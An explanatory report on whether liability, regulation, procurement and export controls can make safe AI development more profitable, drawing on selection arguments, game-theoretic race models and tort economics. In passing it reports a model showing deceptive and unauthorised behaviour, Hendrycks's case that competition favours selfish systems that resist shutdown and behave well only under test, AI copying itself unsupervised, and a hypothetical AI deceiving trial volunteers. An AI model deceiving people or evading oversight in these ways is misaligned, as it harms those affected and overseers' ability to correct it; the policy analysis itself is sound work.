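# Can law make safe AI commercially fitter? Regulation, liability, insurance, procurement and export controls as selection pressures

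## What does it mean to say that competition selects AI systems, and where does law come in?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, investors and staff. They copy and improve the systems that sell, and drop the rest. Some writers compare this process to natural selection and fear that it favours unsafe systems, because safety work costs money and takes time. Governments can use courts, insurance rules, licences, public contracts and export controls to make careless development more expensive or careful development more profitable. Judging how well this works takes both economic theory and evidence from other dangerous industries and from AI companies.

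On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks and the transfer of more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work. Amodei said no incident had forced the decision. He also wrote of "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

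Now suppose that a rival of equal skill starts training in November and releases its model six weeks sooner. For those six weeks it has the better product. Customers build their software around it, and some never come back because switching takes effort. If the rival's model harms nobody, or only people who didn't buy it, customers have no reason to punish the rival for rushing. Other developers conclude that spending six weeks on safety work would lose them six weeks of sales.

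Not all of Anthropic's actual rivals are so careless. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems spoke of a "trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The trade-off matters here because a model that finishes long jobs alone is worth more to customers than one that keeps stopping to ask. Each company explained its delay by its own standards, which it can lower.

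### Variation, inheritance and unequal success

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and the differences affect how well individuals survive and reproduce. None of these conditions requires genes. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich find all three in ordinary markets, where products differ, most descend from earlier products, and buyers decide which lines continue.

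AI development easily meets the conditions for selection. Models differ in skill, price and caution. An engineer can copy a model exactly and then fine-tune the copy (train it further for a particular job), and the result keeps much of the original's behaviour. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they usually reuse the architecture, data and training environments of its predecessors. Companies also imitate one another's ways of working. Success is unequal, as customers abandon some models, and investors fund some firms and let others close.

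Commercial fitness is how well a product, practice or firm survives and spreads in the market, through revenue, investment and imitation. A selection pressure is any feature of the environment that makes some traits spread at the expense of others. A fitness landscape, a term from biology, is like hilly ground where each position is a combination of traits and the height is how well that combination does. Firms tend to move uphill, by design or by copying a neighbour. A fine for careless release lowers the height of the combinations that include it. This report is concerned with safe traits, which are properties of an AI system, or practices of its developer, that lower the chance of serious harm to others.

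Selection goes on at several levels at once, and law does not reach all of them.

| Level | What varies | How it passes on | What law can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dispositions stored in trained parameters | Copying, fine-tuning, reuse of data and methods | Nothing directly |
| Product | Filters, price, terms of use, the model inside | New versions, rivals' imitations | Bar sale, order a recall, award damages |
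| Practice | Testing, security, release schedules | Imitation, staff who change employers | Impose duties, require audits |
| Firm | Capital, leadership, reputation | Growth, investment, takeovers | Fine, license, exclude from contracts |

Law can influence an AI model only through the people who train and sell it. The threat of penalties may lead them to test more or train differently, which may then change how the model behaves. Either step can fail. Developers have imperfect control over a model's dispositions even when they try to shape them. Rai reports that GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, which presumably no one at OpenAI wanted. Bankruptcy can also remove a firm without removing its practices, because former employees may take them to their next employer.

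### Hendrycks's argument that competition favours selfish systems

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition of this kind will tend to produce selfish AI systems. He uses "selfish" roughly as biologists do, to describe behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it.

Hendrycks argues that companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI will outperform those that keep people in charge. He expects supervisors to check less as months pass without a visible mistake. Systems with weaker constraints also have more options. For example, an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option open to one told "don't break the law", plus some profitable illegal ones. Systems built into a company's daily operations are harder to switch off, so they tend to stay in use. None of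 this requires anyone to want a selfish machine. Hendrycks also doesn't expect the forces that restrain selfish humans, such as kinship and the exchange of favours, to protect people from AI systems that have little to gain from them.

He sees the drift already under way. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Developers then moved to deep learning, which performs better but is harder to inspect. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that AI systems are becoming more selfish, because a system can be harder to inspect without being more selfish.

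Law gets little space in the paper and comes late, after long discussions of training objectives, artificial consciences and coalitions of AI systems. Hendrycks recommends regulating AI on the model of aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs before they enter service and keeps updating its rules with the lessons learned, and deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in about twenty years. Aviation rules followed crashes, but he wants AI rules to come before disasters. He adds that hostile states have agreed on treaties about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Hendrycks does not discuss there how a rule changes the relative profits of the firms it covers, although an appendix mentions that regulations can influence the fitness of car designs. He ends by going beyond regulation and advising companies and countries to cooperate to eliminate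 competitive pressure itself.

### The reply from domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that the conditions are a bare minimum and that processes meeting them can be more or less Darwinian. They take this idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations along several dimensions, including how faithfully copies resemble originals and how smoothly success changes with small changes in traits. AI development differs from biological evolution. Ideas pass between companies as well as from one model to its successor, and engineers redesign systems in large jumps. Most importantly, people with foresight choose which variations to try and which systems to keep.

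That makes AI development look more like dog breeding than wolf evolution. Biologists commonly define domestication by control over reproduction. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, so competition to reproduce favoured meekness. Similarly, GPT-5 exists because people decided to build it, not because GPT-4 defeated other models in the wild. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a shorter version for general readers, lists designers, programmers, consumers and regulators as the people who do the selecting.

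The two philosophers caution that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army that selects AI systems for lethality will get lethal systems. The philosophers also agree that Hendrycks's fears would apply if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, because blind selection could then take hold again.

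Boudry and Friederich seem to be right that selection need not produce selfishness. When somebody chooses the survivors, the result depends on what that person wants. But the companies choosing AI systems are in a race, and a company under pressure may keep a dangerous system that outperforms its rivals. The Astra episode fits both Boudry and Friederich's account and Hendrycks's. OpenAI saw a bad trait and withheld the model, as a breeder would. But the trait appeared in a model that had become more persistent, and customers pay for persistence. Hendrycks worries about this kind of link between a bad trait and one that sells.

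Boudry and Friederich's historical examples, aviation and nuclear power, became safer while firms competed. This refutes the claim that competition always erodes safety, but regulators oversaw both industries throughout, so the examples cannot show what the market would have done alone. They themselves add the condition that consumer preferences, strict regulation and liability set the selection pressures. Boudry even thinks that nuclear regulation has gone too far and made reactors needlessly slow and costly to build. Both philosophers concede that AI is a harder case, because it can fail in far more ways than a reactor can and engineers understand its workings far less well.

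The disagreement affects how lawmakers should design rules. If Hendrycks is right, every developer is under steady pressure to drop constraints, and a rule that misses some developers helps them win. Rules would then have to cover nearly everyone, start early and probably slow the race itself. If Boudry and Friederich are right, lawmakers can influence the identifiable people who already choose between systems by changing what those people gain from each choice. Lawmakers would also have to take special care to keep the copying of AI systems under human control. This view doesn't support leaving the industry alone, because regulators are among the selectors its optimism depends on.

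### Why the market alone underpays for safety

Whether AI developers select for safety depends on what they earn from it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while they were at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) name three usual sources of incentives to make products safe: market forces, liability law, and regulation by industry or government. In an ideal market, liability law and regulation would be unnecessary because buyers would know how dangerous each product was and pay less for the risky ones, so companies would invest the right amount in safety. AI markets fall short of this ideal in several ways.

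Much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the sale. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver. When a court buys biased software to assess defendants before trial, the bias harms the defendants rather than the court. Economists call such harm a negative externality, and a company that does not pay for it has little commercial reason to prevent it. The comparison with airlines is weakest here, because an airline's customers are on the aircraft and care a good deal about crashes, while a company that buys an AI system may lose nothing when that system helps a stranger commit a crime.

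Buyers also cannot tell how safe a system is. Passengers cannot evaluate aviation software, and hardly any customer can evaluate a large neural network. If a careful and a careless developer make the same assurances, buyers have no reason to pay the careful one more, and it cannot recover its extra spending. Buyers could wait to see which systems fail, but that is a poor method when a failure may be irreversible. Developers may also be overconfident about their systems, so even an honest assurance may be weak evidence of safety.

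A company that ships first may also gain market share, lock in customers and secure scarce hardware and talent. Suppose each developer wants to finish as high as possible, and one cuts its safety work to move faster. Its expected rank rises and its rivals' ranks fall, so they cut their safety work too. The final ranking may be the same as if nobody had cut anything, but every system is riskier.

Askell and colleagues do not claim that this race is inevitable. Late entrants can learn from the leader's research and often do better, and the argument holds only where being early is worth at least a moderate amount. It is hard to tell from share prices how much being early is worth in AI today. Anthropic's valuation reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, and had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the time Scripps News reported on the delay. But AI shares in general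 were falling, so the drop does not show how much caution cost. Askell and colleagues also deliberately assume the worst case, in which companies care only about profit. Employees and managers often care about harm for its own sake, which may partly explain the delays at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Drug companies also gain from speed, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces have together made drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. This raises the lowest level to which competition can push safety. The explanation is only an inference from one comparison, but it describes what AI law would have to achieve.

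### Selection and anticipation

Natural selection works by elimination, and law sometimes does too. Boudry and Friederich recount how the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and how the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But companies, unlike animals, can anticipate new laws and adapt to them. A developer that expects to pay damages next year can change its design this year, so no firm has to fail first. For the gravest harms, law can work only through anticipation, because the accident might leave no functioning court to hold the company to account, or no solvent company to pay.

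Developers won't change their behavior in anticipation of a rule unless they expect the government to enforce it. They also prepare for whatever inspectors can measure, which is a problem if, as Hendrycks warns, an AI system might behave well only under test. Companies also try to shape the rules they foresee. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called in his November essay for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, and that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. Such appeals may be sincere, but they also commercially benefit a company that already pays for safety, since a mandatory rule makes its rivals pay too.

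Safe practice becomes more profitable once its extra costs are smaller than the penalties it avoids and the business it wins. Governments have five main ways to shift that balance. Liability rules make developers pay the people their systems harm. Insurance turns the risk of such a payment into a regular premium, which insurers can lower for more careful developers. Licences, audits and approval before release keep a system off the market until its developer meets certain safety requirements. Government purchasing gives developers a financial reason to meet a standard, because agencies can refuse to buy from those that don't. Export controls restrict who may obtain advanced chips or models across a border, and a government could make safe practice a condition of access.

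## How large must a penalty or reward be before safe developers come out ahead?

Take two developers that sell similar models and each earn R a year before paying for safety. One spends an extra c on testing, security and slower releases. The other saves that money, but a regulator may fine it and the people its systems harm may sue. Let F be the fine and p the probability in any year that the careless developer has to pay it. Let L be the damages a court would award and q the probability of such an award. Finally, let m be profit that only a safe developer can earn, for example from a government contract. In an average year the safe developer makes R − c + m and the careless one makes R − pF − qL. R cancels out, so the safe developer earns more when

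c < pF + qL + m

In this payoff condition, p and q should strictly be the amounts by which safety work lowers the two probabilities, because careful developers also have accidents and regulators sometimes fine the wrong firm. If safety work barely changes the chance of paying damages, qL can be small even when the damages are large.

| Term | What it measures | What governments can do to it |
|---|---|---|
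| c | Extra cost of safety, including sales lost through delay | Subsidise testing; bind rivals to the same delay |
| p | Chance of a fine that safety work avoids | Audit and inspect more often |
| F | Size of the fine | Raise the legal maximum |
| qL | Expected damages that safety work avoids | Change liability rules; require insurance |
| m | Profit open only to safe developers | License, buy selectively, tie export permission to safety |

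m is largest when a developer needs a licence to sell. If it cannot sell without meeting a safety requirement, m is its whole profit from that market. L also has a limit, because a bankrupt firm cannot pay more than it owns.

### A worked example

The figures are illustrative, apart from the two legal maximums. Suppose safety costs a developer $150 million a year and a regulator punishes a violation with probability 0.2. For now, the example leaves out damages and special contracts. California caps its fine at $1 million per violation, so the expected fine is $0.2 million and the developer gains $149.8 million by ignoring the rule. Better enforcement would hardly help, since even certain punishment would leave the developer $149 million ahead. With a 0.2 probability of punishment, the authorities would have to prove 750 separate violations before ignoring the rule stopped being profitable.

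The European Union can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its turnover. If turnover is $40 billion, the largest fine is $1.2 billion and the expected fine is $240 million, which puts the safe developer $90 million ahead.

That result fails if the probability of punishment drops below 0.125, or if the regulator usually imposes much less than the maximum. A developer with the same safety costs but a turnover below $25 billion still does better by breaking the rule, so a percentage fine deters large firms more than small ones that are trying to catch up.

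Delay matters even more. A developer with sales of $40 billion a year sells about $4.6 billion in six weeks. If a six-week delay loses it 5 per cent of those sales, and half the lost revenue would have been profit, c rises from $150 million to about $265 million and the careless developer is ahead again. A rule that makes every rival wait removes most of that loss, because customers then have no faster supplier.

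### Imitation and tipping points

The payoff condition compares two developers at one moment. To see what happens as firms copy whoever earns more, evolutionary game theorists use the replicator equation. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, apply it to AI regulation. If x is the share of developers that are safe, then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(payoff of safe − payoff of unsafe)

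The left side is the speed at which the share changes. The factor x(1 − x) is zero when all developers behave alike, because nobody has a different example to copy, and it is largest when they are evenly split. The sign of the last bracket determines whether the share rises or falls. If p, F and the other terms stay fixed, the bracket equals pF + qL + m − c and never changes sign, so safe practice either spreads to everyone or dies out. Once the fine is past the break-even point, raising it further only makes safe practice spread faster.

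A tipping point arises when the advantage of safety grows with the share of developers who practise it. Suppose safety still costs $150 million and the fine is $500 million. Safe developers report careless rivals, and inspectors have fewer suspects to watch, so the probability of punishment rises linearly from 0.1 when nobody is safe to 0.5 when everyone is. The expected fine is $50 million plus $200 million times x, so the bracket equals 200x − 100, in millions of dollars. It changes from negative to positive when the safe share passes one half. Under the same law, safe practice therefore dies out if 30 per cent of developers are safe at the start but spreads to everyone if 60 per cent are.

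In such a market, a temporary measure can have a permanent effect. When safe developers have a 30 per cent share, they are $40 million a year behind, so a subsidy slightly above that amount would make their share grow. The government could end the subsidy once their share passed 50 per cent. A lapse in enforcement could also permanently reverse the change. A fine of $1.5 billion would remove the tipping point, because safe developers would then come out ahead at any share above zero.

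The advantage can also shrink as safety spreads. When nearly everyone is careful, the one developer that rushes may win most of the early customers. The market then settles at a mixture of safe and careless firms. It isn't obvious which pattern fits AI. The equation's smooth curve is also a rough guide at best, because there are so few frontier developers (the firms that train the most capable general models) that one firm's change of policy could move x by ten or twenty percentage points.

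### Races with a prize at the end

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes the race for customers in the developers' payoffs. Two developers work through W rounds to reach a breakthrough worth B, and earn a smaller income from intermediate products on the way. A safe developer pays for precautions. A careless one skips them and works s times as fast, but with probability r it suffers a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to imitate those with higher payoffs and occasionally try another strategy at random.

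Suppose the prize is much larger than the income along the way. Two safe developers finish together and share the prize. Two careless ones also share it, but they finish sooner, so they earn s times as much per round, and they keep the prize with probability 1 − r. Developers as a group therefore do better with safety when s(1 − r) is less than 1, that is, when r > 1 − 1/s.

The threshold for imitation is different. Suppose a developer is equally likely to face a safe or a careless rival. A safe developer wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against a careless one, so it wins three times as much on average. Imitation favours safety only when 3s(1 − r) < 1, or r > 1 − 1/(3s).

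If careless developers work 1.5 times as fast, developers choose safety without any law when the risk of disaster is above about 78 per cent. Between about 33 and 78 per cent, they become careless even though all of them would earn more if all were safe, so regulation helps. Below about 33 per cent, Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would slow beneficial work.

A 30 per cent risk of disaster can count as beneficial in the model because only developers can lose. In the main version the disaster ruins only the careless firm, and in a variant its competitors share the loss. If each disaster also did outsiders nine times as much harm as it did the developer, the threshold for the common good would fall from 33 per cent to about 3 per cent. Counting what outsiders gain from faster progress would raise it again. The warning about over-regulation is therefore sound for harms that stay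 within the industry, but weak where most of the harm falls on outsiders.

When many teams compete, at least one will probably cut corners and win. Regulation therefore helps under a wider range of conditions, and there are no longer any conditions under which developers choose safety unaided. A strategy of staying safe until a rival cuts corners doesn't solve the problem in a short race either.

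The length of the race also determines which penalties work. In the model, a careless developer that is caught loses its income for that round. If the prize is near, this loss is trivial and only speed matters. If the prize is far off, current income matters most, so the chance of detection has a strong effect. Most developers are then safe anyway, and at low disaster risks Han and colleagues would even relax monitoring. A fine on current revenue may therefore do little to a developer that expects to dominate the market next year, while an order to stop training would hurt it badly. Today's AI companies are in both kinds of race to some degree, since they sell products every month and also hope for a decisive lead.

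*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) then let safe developers slow a careless rival, for instance by reporting it or refusing to collaborate, or speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slowed the developer that took it. Punishment reduced carelessness in the middle range of risk even when it was inefficient. When it slowed the punisher little and the target a lot, it also suppressed fast development at low risk, which the model counts as beneficial. Rewards avoided that side effect but were usually weaker. They beat punishment only when they were large and sped up the recipient much more than they slowed the giver.

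Han and colleagues recommend rewards while a technology's risk is unknown and strong sanctions once the risk is known to be high, as with new aircraft. The advice on rewards again doesn't account for outsiders, who would be harmed by a mistaken guess that the risk was low.

A possible compromise is to apply sanctions only to developers that have voluntarily committed to safety. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes a version of this in which carelessness fell sharply in the middle range of risk and low-risk work did not slow down.

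### Users and regulators also respond to incentives

The race models take enforcement as given, while newer models include the regulator's incentives to enforce. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which users choose whether to trust an AI system, developers choose whether to comply with regulation, and regulators choose whether to enforce it. Regulators earn more when more people adopt AI, for example through taxes on sales, but pay for inspections.

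In one version of their model, Balabanova and colleagues add journalists who investigate regulators, and users adopt AI only if they hear that the regulator is doing its job. Safe development with honest enforcement survives small disturbances if the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety, the regulator gains more from the adoption of AI than enforcement costs it, and journalists have enough reputation at stake to justify the cost of investigating. The first condition is the payoff condition with certain detection and no damages or rewards, but the second is new. In their calculations the penalty is three times the extra cost of safety, well above the minimum, yet safe development is no longer stable if enforcement costs the regulator more than it gains. Legislators can therefore set a large penalty F and still get a detection probability p near zero if they underfund the agency.

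In the other version, journalists investigate developers directly. Users then abandon unsafe products, so m becomes the developer's entire revenue and safe development can survive without enforcement. Balabanova and colleagues suggest that good reporting can replace formal regulation. Reporting can do this only if unsafe AI harms the people who use it, as it does in their model. If a system mainly helps its users harm others, accurate reporting may attract customers.

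*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models the same users and developers meeting repeatedly. Users can adopt a system blindly, refuse it, check it every time, or check less often after a run of good experiences. The model has three lasting outcomes: users reject AI while developers make it unsafe, users widely adopt unsafe AI, or users widely adopt safe AI. Safe AI is widely adopted only if the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety and checks cost little enough that users keep making them occasionally.

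The payoffs in the model explain why both fines and affordable checks are necessary. A user who checks will leave a careless developer after one round, so frequent checks can deter carelessness even if the fine is small. But once all developers are safe, users save money by no longer checking, and then only the fine restrains developers. Fines without affordable checks can also fail, because users who expect unsafe systems stay away, and a developer with no customers gains nothing by paying for safety.

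### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

The penalties discussed so far fall on a single developer. But many AI products involve two firms, a general developer that trains the model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a minimum safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe.

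Their simplest case uses abstract units for safety, revenue and cost. The product earns revenue equal to its final safety level, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose the firms split revenue equally.

1. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25. The product reaches 0.50, and each firm earns 0.25 in revenue, pays 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.
2. The government now requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49. This looks harmless, because the product already exceeds it.
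3. The general developer asks what would happen if it added nothing. The specialist would have to supply all 0.49, at a cost of about 0.240, and would receive 0.245. It would barely make a profit, but it would stay in business.
4. The general developer would then receive 0.245 without spending anything, which beats 0.1875. It stops investing, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 causes a larger drop, of almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the general developer prefers to keep investing. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs and revenue of this form, some weak standard lowers safety whenever both firms receive part of the revenue.

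Standards for both firms can avoid this. If the general developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The firms could not achieve this by agreement alone, because the specialist moves last and would earn more by doing less than it had agreed. Because the law makes the agreement credible, companies have a reason to ask for regulation besides imposing costs on their rivals.

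The result depends on buyers paying for safety. If they pay less, firms invest less voluntarily, so a weak standard has less effort to displace, and none if buyers pay nothing. Buyers of AI often can't judge safety and often don't bear the harm, so the damage from backfiring may be small in practice. Backfiring should worry lawmakers most in fields such as medicine, where customers do care about safety and a rule might cover only the firm that deals with them.

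### How much weight the models can bear

Most of these models divide developers into safe and unsafe, although real firms can vary how much testing they do. They also generally assume that an enforcing regulator can recognise unsafe conduct when it checks. If a careless developer can pass as safe, it collects m and avoids F without paying c. Raising the rewards then attracts more impostors, so larger payments only help if inspectors can tell careless developers from safe ones.

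None of the models above takes its numbers from the finances or behaviour of real AI developers. In 2019 Han and colleagues turned to theory because data on the AI race were hard to obtain. Balabanova and colleagues wrote in 2025 that clear data on the effects of different regulations were still lacking. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists the joint evolution of AI firms and regulation as a subject for future research, along with experiments on how the parties make decisions.

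Buscemi and colleagues used language models to simulate users, developers and regulators. When users could base their trust on the regulator's reputation, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o moved towards trust and safe development, while agents running on Mistral Large showed little trust. Because the results depended on the language model, we can't use them to predict how actual companies would behave.

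The models are more useful for finding mistakes in a proposed law than for setting the size of a fine. A legislator can use them to check who enforces the rule, whether it covers both firms in a supply chain, and whether it affects the gains from being first. The size of the fine depends on c and p, and outsiders know little about either. Developers rarely publish what safety costs them in lost sales, and regulators of frontier AI have punished too few violations for anyone to estimate the odds of punishment.

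## Do liability rules make safer AI more profitable?

Tort law already applies to AI developers, so a person harmed by an AI system can sue the developer without waiting for a regulator to act. The expected damages that safety work avoids are the qL term in the payoff condition. Their size depends on what victims have to prove and whether the developer can pay.

### How damages make care pay

Suppose a careless developer's models do $400 million of harm to other people in an average year, and $150 million of safety work would cut that harm to $100 million. Assume for now that every victim sues and recovers the full loss. Under strict liability, the careless developer pays $400 million, while a careful one pays $150 million for safety and $100 million for the remaining harm, or $250 million in total. Under negligence, the careless developer still pays $400 million, but the careful one pays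 only for the safety work and owes nothing for the remaining harm. Safety work therefore saves a developer $150 million under strict liability. It saves $250 million under negligence, provided that courts can tell careful developers from careless ones.

The rules differ more when the developer decides whether to release a model at all. Suppose the careful developer would earn $80 million from a model after paying for safety, and the model would still cause $100 million of harm to other people. Under negligence, the developer releases the model and keeps the money. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm and would lose $20 million, so it holds the model back until the model can be made safer. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) explains that negligence affects how carefully people carry on an activity, while strict liability also affects how much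 of it they do.

Courts judge care partly by what other firms do. American courts treat a breach of industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). This could create a tipping point like those in the evolutionary models. If most developers test for dangerous abilities, one that skips the tests will probably lose in court, but if nobody tests, a victim has little evidence of negligence. Judges can still require more care than is customary. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for sailing without working radios, although the industry had not generally adopted them.

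### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell named four considerations for deciding when governments should rely on lawsuits and when on rules set in advance. For AI, some of these favor lawsuits and others favor rules.

| Consideration | Liability does better when | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Firms understand the risk better than regulators | Developers usually do |
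| Ability to pay | The firm's assets cover the harm | True of ordinary accidents, false of catastrophes |
| Threat of suit | Victims can find and prove the cause | Often they can't |
| Running costs | Harm is rare, so courts have few cases | Courts act only after harm, but each case is slow and expensive |

Shavell's analysis supports using lawsuits for harms that victims can trace and firms can afford to compensate, and regulation for the rest. Van der Merwe and colleagues also favor using both. They would choose regulation if they could have only one, but they value liability as a stopgap and a supplement. A court can judge precautions that no regulator had thought of, and companies find it harder to lobby many courts than one agency.

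### Proof, scattered harm and slow courts

If someone uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank password, she may never learn that AI was involved or who developed it. Even if she does, the developer can blame the company that adapted the model or the thief who misused it. Courts generally excuse a defendant when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies have weakened that defence by warning publicly about misuse. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges interpret foreseeability flexibly, and that some have protected gun makers from liability even for misuse that anyone could foresee.

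These obstacles quickly weaken the incentive. In the example above, safety work that costs $150 million prevents $300 million of harm a year. If victims recover less than half of their losses, strict liability no longer makes that work worth the cost. Under negligence the threshold is lower, at 37.5 per cent, because a careful developer owes no damages.

When a harm costs ten million people $20 each, the total is $200 million, but nobody hires a lawyer over $20. Collective lawsuits help with this, and all EU countries now have procedures for them, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). They don't help when an AI system interferes in an election, because no voter has suffered an injury that a court can value in money.

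Lawsuits can also take years or even decades to reach judgment, and most claims settle first, so courts produce few precedents to guide developers. A developer that expects to dominate the market next year has little reason to fear damages in the 2030s, although the cost and embarrassment of a long case may still influence it.

### Firms that cannot pay

Now suppose that carelessness also creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of $1 trillion in harm, which the $150 million of safety work would prevent. If we ignore the smaller accidents, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, so the work is a bargain for society. But a developer with $100 billion in assets can pay no more than that, so its expected damages are only $100 million, and it saves $50 million by skipping the work. Its calculation would be the same if the possible harm were $2 trillion.

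Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it might owe. If a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt any developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a developer with $10 billion in assets expects to pay only $10 million a year, and so has less reason to be careful than a richer rival. Liability for catastrophes can therefore favour weakly funded developers over rich ones, and rich ones may respond by moving dangerous work into small subsidiaries. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, found evidence of this in American industry, where small companies multiplied in sectors whose hazards take years to appear.

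The $100 billion in the example stands for whatever the owners can lose. Investors valued Anthropic at around $1.3 trillion in late November, far more than its cash and equipment are worth, so a trillion-dollar claim would hurt its shareholders. But a share price largely reflects expected profits. A disaster on that scale might wipe out those expectations before any court ruled, and the threat of a judgment would then add little to the loss the owners already feared.

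### Weil's proposal

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts treat the development of frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Developers would then be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for the harm their systems foreseeably cause, however careful they had been. Weil thinks courts consider too narrow a set of questions in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to others. A developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability for negligence, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would fail. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to act on that knowledge.

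Courts may not impose strict liability on AI developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify as abnormally dangerous, but they note that judges rarely add to the list of such activities. Judges also tend not to apply the doctrine to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it, which could exclude most released models. A legislature would probably have to impose strict liability instead.

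Strict liability alone doesn't address judgment-proof firms, which can't pay the damages they would owe, so Weil would add punitive damages for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, struggling to find volunteers, manipulates people into joining. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. The harm falls short of a catastrophe, but the case shows that the system deceives people in ways its makers never intended. A more cunning system might have waited for a chance to do far more damage. Weil would make the company pay for both the victims' injuries and the uninsurable risk it took.

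In the trillion-dollar example, the developer couldn't pay for $900 billion of the harm, which works out to an expected $900 million a year. If near misses were ten times as common as catastrophes, one would happen every hundred years on average, and a punitive award of $90 billion for each would restore the missing incentive. The developer could just afford that. If near misses were only twice as common as catastrophes, each award would have to be $450 billion, which the developer couldn't pay.

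Weil accepts this limit. He estimates that a thousand warnings for every catastrophe would let punitive damages cover harms a thousand times larger than anyone could insure, but that ten would probably be too few for the most extreme risks. If warnings are rare, he would consider requiring approval before release as a backstop. His own example suggests that they might be rare where they matter most, because a system that hides its intentions well gives no warning.

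American law on punitive damages is another obstacle. Courts usually award them only for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. A near miss that cost its victims $50 million would therefore usually support less than $500 million in punitive damages, far below $90 billion. Courts would also have to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that never happened. Weil treats this as a research problem for technical safety experts, but until they solve it, the awards would be close to guesswork.

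The objection that worries most legislators is that strict liability would stifle innovation. Weil replies that if a system's benefits outweigh its risks, the developer and its customers can afford to pay for the harm. Liability would slow development only when expected damages came close to the benefits, and society should want caution then. He also rejects the comparison with nuclear power, where Congress capped liability in 1957. Regulators can write sensible rules for reactors because engineers know how to make them safe, but nobody yet knows what rules would make a very powerful AI system safe. He thinks a cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes.

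In his reply on innovation, Weil assumes that developers and their customers receive most of the benefits. He admits that safety research is an exception because it helps everyone, so developers will do too little of it even if they expect to pay for every accident. Other industries provide more exceptions.

### What liability did to other industries

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers that faced different expected liability costs. Firms with higher costs did more research and introduced more new products when those costs were low or moderate, but the relationship reversed when they were very high. For the average firm in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 per cent. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would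 expect if firms were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. The study measures innovation rather than injuries, and firms with different liability costs may differ in other ways.

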